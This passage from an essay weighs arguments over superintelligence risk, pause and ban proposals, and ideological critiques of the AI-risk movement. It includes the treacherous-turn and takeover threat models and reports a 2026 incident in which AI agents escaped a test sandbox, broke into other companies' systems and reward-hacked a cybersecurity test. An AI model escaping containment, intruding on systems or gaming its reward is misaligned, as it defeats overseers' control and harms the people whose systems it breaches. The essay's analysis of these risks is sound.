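The third step is that those tests may not show how a machine will behave once it is powerful. A machine that understands its situation has reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever its goals, and to stop behaving well once people can no longer control it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. A Google DeepMind researcher who signs as Xerxes made a similar point about AI in July 2026: "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the remark in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is one hope for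 getting round the problem, because it relies less on the model's outward behaviour.

Fukuyama observed that engineers improve a product by watching it fail. The fear in the fourth step is that they might not be able to do this with a superintelligence. Bostrom argued that it might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to get its way against everyone else's opposition. Nobody could then switch it off and try again. Accelerationists such as Narayanan reply that many competing AIs would hold one another in check, but that works only if the AIs don't find it easier to cooperate with each other than with us.

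Small doubts about each of the four steps add up. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, arrives at a 41 per cent chance of disaster. The result is 81 per cent if each step gets 95 per cent, and 6 per cent if each gets 50. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of all four for machines that companies build with anything like present methods and understanding. The philosopher William MacAskill is less certain, and *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces his view that the risk of an AI takeover is perhaps 1 to 40 per cent and that the right response is many partial remedies.

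Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that would bar anyone from keeping more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Under the treaty, states would be ready to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. This is reasonable at the odds they give but much harder to defend at 1 per cent, because enforcing the treaty could itself start a war.

### A warning in 2023 and a ban in 2025

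People who accept some version of this argument have asked for very different things. The mildest text is the single sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Its signers hold that the world should treat the danger of AI wiping out humanity as "a global priority", as it does pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not Meta's leaders. The organisers wanted to make the worry easier to voice and to "open up discussion", according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Because the sentence proposes no policy, people who wanted to build superintelligence carefully could sign it alongside people who wanted nobody to build it.

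The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The Statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and only with "strong public buy-in". It has drawn more than 71,000 signatures.

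Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opened with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), adds Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti. It names no head of a leading AI company.

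One signer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says in the release that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right that the prohibition is conditional, but it would work as a ban until someone met the conditions. The conditions are also vague. The institute doesn't say how many scientists make a consensus or who would measure public support. The definition of superintelligence varies too. The preamble to the Statement describes machines that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release uses "most". A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and office work but failed at much else might meet the press release's definition but not the preamble's.

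In a poll of Americans that the institute published alongside the Statement, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the present, unregulated course. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure counts undecided people as opponents. The 64 per cent figure is a better measure of support for waiting.

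### The Hugging Face incident

Until the summer of 2026, critics could fairly say that these arguments were theoretical and concerned machines that did not exist. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They had broken into at least two other companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

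People with no connection to MIRI began to make similar arguments. Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), legislators behind three state AI safety laws called such behaviour "a warning shot to us all" and urged the companies to coordinate a slowdown. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic before his stock options vested, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". People viewed these posts over 100 million times, according to Kim in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Trump's "hoax" posts came less than a week later, so the argument had become prominent but had not persuaded everyone with influence.

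The incident is evidence for the second and third steps. Fortune (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic have blamed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A model can learn to get the reward in ways its trainers never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. This is a small version of the gap between scores and intentions that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The barriers around the agents also failed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei adds that agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. That should worry anyone who expects many AIs to keep one another in check, although these agents all belonged to one company and might have less in common with a rival company's agents.

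The incident is much weaker evidence about the other two steps. The agents were not superintelligent, and Amodei accepts that they hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Cheating on a test is also very different from seeking control of the world. Better engineering may prevent a repeat. OpenAI has added monitoring that should alert its safety and security staff within 30 minutes and automatically pause the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time. A sceptic can reasonably attribute the incident to negligence with powerful software.

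Amodei replies that more capable systems with the same flaws could be catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of them could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His estimate concerns machines nobody had yet built, and even that disaster would fall far short of extinction.

### Pacing the frontier

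A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They worried that AI systems might soon do most AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than human understanding, and that no company or country dares to slow down alone.

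A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signers on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Zvi reprinted a rough early tally, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 per cent of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind combined. The letter is therefore strong evidence of alarm among senior researchers, but it can't show what most employees think.

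Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, find three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to handle the risk. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they conclude that the government should prepare now with measures that would still be worthwhile if the danger proved exaggerated. This case is more modest than the one Yudkowsky and Soares make, and it can hold even if extinction is quite doubtful.

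Amodei went beyond the letter on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He had seen little sense in the pause proposed in 2023, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compared studying it with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them, and he thinks an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk.

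He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes this last step as a ladder with four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. His essay has no signatories, but Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind soon backed it, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

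Verification is the hardest part of the plan. Amodei takes the Cold War treaties on nuclear missiles as a model for a speed limit on self-improving AI. Satellites can count missiles, but as The New Indian Express points out, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering ordinary questions. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China while asking its government to cooperate. The article contrasts this with a mathematical model of a two-country race, in which the leader may pause while the follower sprints to catch up. In that model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting off its chips does not have the same effect.

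### Why supporters of a ban distrust pacing

Some of the distrust is about wording. Soares called the employees' letter progress but objected to phrases such as "may need" and "pace". He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Zvi preferred Soares's version but thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures, and that the ambiguity let people with different fears sign the same text. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause. *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, described that language as "deliberately vague" and a sign that companies will not lead a slowdown.

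A deeper disagreement is over whether to build very powerful AI at all. Amodei wants to build it, but more carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. For someone who accepts all four steps of the argument, an extra year would help little unless researchers used it to solve the control problem, and Amodei gives no strong reason to expect that they will. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Amodei asserts that the project is safe without explaining why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong.

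Amodei's sequel calls for laws on risk assessment, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It also proposes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) collected objections. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thought the waiting periods were too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can reliably tell in advance how dangerous a model will be, so approving models one at a time would let companies carry on "with a stamp of approval". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence instead.

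Critics also distrust the companies' motives. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with much of the sequel but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft that would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has promised to make strong legislation one of his top priorities. As a test, Bullock proposed that somebody write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

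Supporters of pacing reasonably answer that a ban would also need inspectors and verification tools. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, signed the employees' letter partly because he thought the world might urgently want either a slowdown or an indefinite ban. Some signers are therefore closer to Soares than his criticism suggests.

Even people who want a global pause disagree about whether one company should stop by itself. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes telling safety-minded companies and their employees to quit regardless of what others do. If there is no global pause, he wants such people to be among those building the machines. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* adds that a company's decision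 to stop could alarm governments into acting. Alexander's position assumes that careful builders would make a real difference to the outcome, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

### A technical claim with a movement behind it

Many advocates of restraint dislike their view being called an ideology. They consider it a conditional claim about engineering, that if people build a certain kind of machine with certain methods, they will lose control of it. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, says on its website that extinction is the "default consequence" of creating superintelligence. Soares compares the situation to a bridge. If some engineers gave it a 2 to 20 per cent chance of collapse and others more than 90 per cent, officials would close it regardless of anyone's politics.

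Opponents can attack the argument's premises separately. Amodei has accused the pessimists of a hidden assumption that an AI would pursue a single narrow goal with perfect consistency. A commenter under *On The Adolescence of Technology* answered that this was "a carefully argued conclusion". The two sides can settle this dispute only by looking at how trained systems behave.

But the claim also has a movement behind it, with donors and campaigns. MIRI sought donations in *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, and the Future of Life Institute began a multimillion-dollar national campaign for regulation in February 2026. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* asks for money to create a political constituency that cares about existential risk. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* advocates trying to "guide and sharpen popular energy". It argues that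 correcting people's complaints about data centres can do AI safety more harm than the gain in accuracy is worth, though it still favours tactful corrections. This resembles Yudkowsky's reasoning in 2000, when he judged a law on nanotechnology partly by its effect on his other causes.

The movement also has a moral outlook. How large a risk of extinction is worth taking for new medicines is a value judgment that technical facts can't settle, and the demand for "strong public buy-in" is a democratic principle. Zvi goes further and calls building something that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", meaning wrong whatever good might come of it.

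The organised part of this camp does have an ideology in the descriptive sense. Its members can accept this and still deny that it weakens their forecast, since people who sincerely expected a catastrophe would also raise money and organise. They can also point to Hinton and Bannon, who don't belong to the same community or share a general politics. Yudkowsky's change of mind about building superintelligence also supports their case, because a group that cared only about its own cohesion would have found such a reversal very damaging.

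A more serious objection is that believers keep the belief whatever happens. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) notes that humans are still around three years after the 2023 letter, and claims that most "doomers" have retreated from warning of extinction to warning of unemployment. MIRI, at least, still warns of extinction. Human survival so far also does not refute a warning about machines that nobody has built yet.

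The same answer makes the warning hard to test, because the warning's supporters want to prevent the decisive experiment. Researchers can still test parts of it on weaker systems, such as by checking whether models cheat less as they become more capable, or whether interpretability tools reveal hidden aims. Good results would give MacAskill reason to lower his estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares expect methods that work on weak machines to fail on much stronger ones, so they should say which results would change their minds.

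## The case that superintelligence is itself an ideology

Accelerationists and advocates of restraint argue about what superintelligent machines would do. Ideology critics ask why so many wealthy and powerful people expect such machines at all, and many answer that the idea of superintelligence spread because it serves the powerful. These critics usually make several charges at once. They say that the idea is religious in form, that its promoters treat technology as destiny, that it serves those promoters' interests, and that it comes from a habit of ranking people by intelligence. Each charge needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest. For example, the idea may be religious in form even if its promoters gain nothing from it.

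### Religion without God

Lanier (2000) made an early statement of the case from inside the industry. *ONE HALF A MANIFESTO* gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to six beliefs he found among his friends and colleagues in computing. They held that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are only such patterns, and that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant. They also thought that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity and culture, and that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing power, would make software better as well as faster. They expected computers to master matter and life soon, perhaps around 2020, and thought being human would then be impossible or unrecognisable.

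Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, called this last belief an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world. But he asked readers to judge it separately from the other five, and he doubted it on engineering grounds because hardware was improving much faster than software. Ten years earlier, a program had indexed the files on his laptop in about an hour, but the same job now took all night on a far faster machine. He saw no sign that anyone could write a program able to design its own successor.

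Later developments have badly weakened the engineering argument. Engineers overcame the obstacle by training systems on huge amounts of data instead of programming each ability by hand, and those systems improved as hardware did. But 2020 passed without the upheaval his colleagues expected.

Lanier admitted that his opponents did not all think alike. Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity, soon replied in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* that he agreed with Lanier about subjective experience. He therefore rejected part of the creed that Lanier had attributed to people like him.

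In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by roboticists and futurists, including Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both he found authors who feel out of place in a divided world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and hope to live there in purified bodies. For the futurists, the purified body is a computer running a copy of the mind. Geraci also thought these promises helped researchers win prestige and funding.

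To establish the religious charge, a critic needs evidence that believers got the pattern from religion or that they protect it from contrary evidence as an article of faith. Resemblance isn't enough, because almost any warning of disaster or promise of relief looks a little like scripture. Geraci's comparison fits Kurzweil well, since he promises a kind of immortality, but it fits Yudkowsky and Soares less well, since they think machines built with present methods would kill everyone, believers included.

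In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) extends the charge to Bostrom and objects that software pursuing a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom's argument treats power only as a means to whatever goal the machine already has, so it does not depend on domination being the ultimate purpose.

In *Artificial Religion*, Coeckelbergh (2026) looks for religious roots in Western thinking about machines generally. If he is right, a religious background can't distinguish believers in superintelligence from their critics, who grew up in the same culture.

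### Seven movements under one acronym

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, made the most ambitious version of the case. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements and published a paper on it in the journal First Monday in 2024. Torres had already set out the history for general readers in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

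| Movement | Central idea | Link that Torres draws |
|---|---|---|
| **Transhumanism** | People should use technology to become more than human | Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, presided over the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962 |
| **Extropianism** | Progress and self-transformation have no limit | It was the first organised form of modern transhumanism; Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part |
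| **Singularitarianism** | The singularity will come and will transform life | It is a variant of transhumanism |
| **Cosmism** | Humans will merge with machines and spread through space | Ben Goertzel, who wrote its manifesto and popularised the term "AGI", was an Extropian |
| **Rationalism** | People can train themselves to reason better | It grew up around Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong |
| **Effective altruism** | People should use evidence to do the most good | It applies rationalist methods to ethics |
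| **Longtermism** | Effects on the far future matter enormously | It came out of effective altruism in the early 2010s |

Torres also cites financial ties, such as those of Jaan Tallinn, who invested early in DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Such overlaps are well documented, and the first four movements are closely linked, but their link to effective altruism is looser. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started one of effective altruism's first organisations to raise money for people in extreme poverty, and they were influenced more by the ethicist Peter Singer than by any Extropian.

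The paper links this history to present harm. Jaiswal (2025) summarizes the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The first wave of eugenicists, inspired by Francis Galton, tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres place the seven movements in a second wave, which began in the 1990s when biotechnology seemed to offer the same improvement within one generation. They argue that these movements inherited the eugenicists' obsession with intelligence and turned it into a wish to create a superior being. Companies that share this wish try to build systems that can do everything.

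Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can test such a system properly, because engineers test a product against its intended use and this one has no defined use. It also needs enormous amounts of energy and data sets too large for anyone to document. Marginalised people bear most of the resulting harm. Talk of extinction then lets the companies responsible present themselves as guardians of safety. Gebru and Torres want engineers to build systems with a clear and limited purpose instead.

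The argument about testing doesn't depend on the one about eugenics, because a machine built for every purpose is harder to certify than one built for a single purpose, whatever ideas inspired it. The historical argument needs evidence that eugenic ideas caused companies to build general systems. A simpler explanation is that one product for every customer makes more money. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit, but considers the ideas just as important. The abstract on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, is more careful and says that a framework rooted in eugenics motivates "much of" the pursuit of AGI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, which have no obvious connection to the Extropian mailing list, also build general models.

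The charge about ranking people combines a claim about the movements with a claim about the forecast. There is evidence for the claim about the movements. In the 1990s Bostrom sent an email to the Extropian list claiming that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He has repudiated the email, though Torres objects that his apology did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Bostrom also listed the possibility that less intellectually gifted people might have more children among the possible threats to humanity's future. In Truthdig, Torres cites a Vox report that effective altruism leaders tested a scoring system that deducted points from members with an IQ below 120.

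These examples should trouble anyone who relies on the movements for moral guidance, but they don't show that the forecast depends on ranking people. A researcher can compare a machine with humans one task at a time, such as proving theorems or breaking into computers, without scoring people or deciding whose life matters more. The charge is harder to rebut for Beff Jezos and for Yudkowsky in 2000, because both could accept a future without human beings.

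### Whether opponents can share a worldview

Torres presents accelerationists and "doomers" as factions of one movement. Both want advanced technology to give humanity's descendants a vast civilisation in space, but they disagree about whether AGI would deliver that future or destroy it. Andreessen described himself as a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share several controversial assumptions. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections and equal laws, and "liberal democracy" would be a useful name for what they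 share.

The label "TESCREAL" doesn't predict whether someone wants to ban superintelligence or build it next year, which is what a legislator needs to know. On that question, Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

The shared assumptions can still affect policy. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough should survive to sustain the population, because that would still leave "a chance of reaching the stars someday". Suppose AGI had a 50 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people. Someone who compared expected deaths and counted only the living would accept at most 4 billion deaths to prevent it, while someone who also counted trillions of future people would accept almost any number that left enough survivors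 to recover.

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, criticizes this kind of arithmetic. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue that if planners multiply even a small probability by a nearly infinite number of future lives, the result outweighs every present concern, including human rights. Their objection is sound. Torres cites Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10⁵⁸ digital people. On that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would be worth 10¹⁸ lives, over a hundred million times the number of people now alive. Any project could claim to lower the risk by that amount, and nobody could check the claim.

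But the warning about AI doesn't depend on these numbers. Even without counting future generations, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. Most people who work on the problem think the danger is close and fairly likely, and Brennan notes that hardly anyone has rearranged their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. Brennan concludes that the disagreement with Torres is mostly about facts, because a person who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it whatever they think of longtermism.

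Many people who warn of superintelligence hold none of the seven TESCREAL ideologies. Signers of the 2025 call for a prohibition include Steve Bannon, a vocal opponent of transhumanism, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and papal adviser. Critics can count such people as TESCREALists only by defining the term very broadly. After Yoshua Bengio published an essay on "rogue AI" that cited Bostrom, Gebru wrote in 2023 that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with TESCREAL, according to People of Color in Tech (2023). Torres defines a TESCREAList as anyone "linked to" more than one of the seven ideologies. If a citation is enough to link someone, nearly everybody who writes about the danger will qualify, so applying the label to them shows little about what they believe.

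Some critics also stretch the label "longtermist" to cover accelerationists. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats Andreessen's claim that slowing AI causes deaths as a longtermist argument. But he meant deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, which kill people now.

Gebru and Torres partly answer these objections. Jaiswal reports that they accept that many people who work on AGI don't subscribe to the seven ideologies, and claim only that those ideologies drive the race to build it. This is easier to defend than a claim about every individual, but it also gives critics less reason to call someone a TESCREAList instead of answering the person's argument.

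### Technology as destiny

Technological determinism is the belief that technology is the main cause of social change, and determinists often add that nobody can stop that change. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, describes a stronger doctrine, that change driven by technology is also good and is the best way to solve any problem. In 2000, Lanier had similarly accused the cybernetic totalists of sharing a belief in "historical predestination" with some of history's worst ideologies.

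In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published by Noema in December 2025, the literary scholar James O'Sullivan explains how such a belief could become self-fulfilling, a process he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". He writes that when executives say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us." Their announcements that AGI is coming whether people like it or not attract investment, young researchers follow the money, and governments put off regulation for fear of handicapping their own companies. Other kinds of AI research are left short of resources.

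A self-fulfilling prophecy still comes true, so this argument gives no reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive, and O'Sullivan doesn't claim that it does. He argues that people are choosing this future and could choose another. His examples include Indigenous organisations that govern data by collective consent and unions that negotiate over the software that manages their members.

A critic who calls someone a determinist has to show that they said no law or collective decision could prevent the outcome, not just that they think it likely. AlgorithmWatch's paper does not always make this distinction. Loi and colleagues quote Altman's statement that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, which is a boast about what his company could do. They also quote MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, who wrote that several trends would have to "effectively grind to a halt" for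 business to continue as usual. This extrapolation may be wrong, but MacAskill and Moorhouse say what would have to happen for it to fail. Loi and colleagues' example of gloomy determinism is an article in which Yudkowsky demanded that governments shut AI development down, which he would hardly have done if he thought it unstoppable.

The charge fits people who say restraint can't work, including Vinge, Amodei and the American officials who cite competition with China. Their claims are about rival governments, and evidence about treaties and inspections could disprove them.

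Loi and colleagues are more convincing about how a forecast can narrow debate. If officials treat superintelligence as inevitable, they ask how to align it with human values but not whether anyone should build it. Supporters of a ban make the same complaint about AI companies.

### Who gains from the story

O'Sullivan thinks the loudest warnings about AI come from the people building it because the warnings help them. A company seems important if its product might end the world, and indispensable if it promises to prevent that. Investors also forgive heavy losses if they believe they are funding humanity's last invention. AlgorithmWatch argues that the fear of extinction doesn't threaten companies' income today, because they keep their profits if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. Rules on workers' rights or discrimination, by contrast, would cost them money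 immediately.

Critics also offer a psychological explanation, which Bristow and colleagues record in *Views on AI aren't binary*: wealthy people worry about extinction because it is almost the only harm from AI that would reach them as soon as everyone else.

This evidence shows that the powerful have a motive to promote the belief, but not that the belief spread because it serves them. If it did, it should do best where it is profitable, and those who profit from it should drop it when it would lose them money. O'Sullivan offers a good test of the second prediction. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company, offered to hire him and anyone who followed. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the fight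 was about profit and never about saving humanity.

The episode is strong evidence that financial interests can override a company's stated mission. It is weaker evidence that the belief itself is a cover for making money, because two of the directors who voted against Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, one of the seven movements. They put the company's value at risk and lost. The result also complicates Gebru and Torres's argument, because if investors decide what happens at OpenAI, the seven ideologies explain less about why it builds what it does. The two accounts are compatible only if the ideas brought OpenAI something that money could not, such as recruits who wanted to save the world.

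Advocates of restraint also have financial backers. Loi and colleagues report that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. One of its fellowships placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. The $336 million is about a fortieth of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, but it drew a great deal of attention in a field with few other donors. This is evidence that the donors have influence, but not that they profit from the belief. Some of them fund research whose conclusions would restrict the industry that made them rich.

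People can also sincerely believe a prediction that benefits them. A review in Lawfare of a book by the science writer Adam Becker compares AGI to the philosopher's stone, on which the Emperor Rudolf II squandered his realm's money. Some of his alchemists surely believed in the stone. Whether a motive is evidence about a prediction's truth is a separate question, and examining the alchemists' chemistry would have been a better way to test their claims than examining their finances.

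### The critics and the events of 2026

Nathalie Maréchal, who writes on technology policy, published a much angrier version of the case on 17 September 2026, eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) describes an "AI cult" whose members want to merge their minds with machines and make most people superfluous. Until 2025 she thought these ideas too absurd to debate, but she changed her mind because "the kooks are now in power".

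The recent events that alarm Maréchal concern wealth. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, partly on the claim that the AI industry was about to create AGI or superintelligence, and the sale briefly made Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire. At the World Economic Forum earlier in the year, Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined within five years. Maréchal calls this hype and objects that mainstream discussion treats AI's power to transform work, the economy and world politics as settled fact, without examining the stranger beliefs behind it.

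The SpaceX sale supports the charge about interests, since a forecast that nobody can yet check helped sell shares. Her description of the belief is less fair. She writes of machines that are sentient, all-knowing and all-powerful, but the forecast doesn't require them to be any of these. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did damage even though they were far from all-knowing or all-powerful. A reader can agree with her that uploading minds is a fantasy and still worry about the next generation of agents.

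*Whose Safety?* (2026) develops the charge about ranking. It draws on the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought takes one kind of person as the model for all humanity. It concludes that the "humanity" AI safety promises to save leaves out Black people. It also argues that fear of catastrophe spurs believers to build superintelligence first. Evidence from the past year is mixed. Amodei warns of catastrophe and continues to build, as this argument would predict. But he has also asked the whole industry to slow down, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his stock options vested.

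AlgorithmWatch's position was easier to defend after the incidents. In its 2025 paper, it had taken long-term risks seriously and said that highly capable models already needed urgent governance, so an escape by such a model gave it no reason to change its position. Gebru and Torres had argued that nobody can properly test a system built to do everything. They can also claim some support from the incidents, since OpenAI lost control of general-purpose agents during a test.

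Their remedy would have only partly helped. A program with one narrow purpose has fewer ways to reach the internet, but it can still learn to earn rewards without doing the intended task. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat drove in circles, repeatedly hitting the same targets and catching fire, and never finished the race.

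## The case that AI is an ordinary or oversold technology

Gebru and Torres's case for building narrower machines doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is possible. Two other groups of critics, which are easily confused, dispute the forecast itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and to spread about as slowly. They don't call themselves sceptics, and they think only people in Silicon Valley would consider their view sceptical. The linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the writer Cory Doctorow think that language models understand nothing and that the word "intelligence" is marketing.

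### Slow use of a fast-improving technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages that people often conflate. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as a coding assistant. In diffusion, people and organisations gradually adopt the product and rearrange their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the economic effects to take decades even if companies could speed up invention without limit, because most of the delay occurs in the two later stages.

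Their main precedent is the electric factory. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners had swapped the steam engine for an electric motor and left everything else in place. They gained much more once they rebuilt their factories around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

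Safety risks slow the spread of AI further. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting a diagnosis a doctor had already made. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

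For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmarks, the standard tests that companies use to compare models. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recall, which language models are good at, and is a poor measure of how well they can prepare a legal filing, a task with no single right answer. They also distrust counts of users. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

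Narayanan presented newer evidence in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 per cent of its tasks, and a company could safely give it those. It might instead have a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task, so a job made up of five such tasks would succeed only 17 per cent of the time.

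### Capability and power

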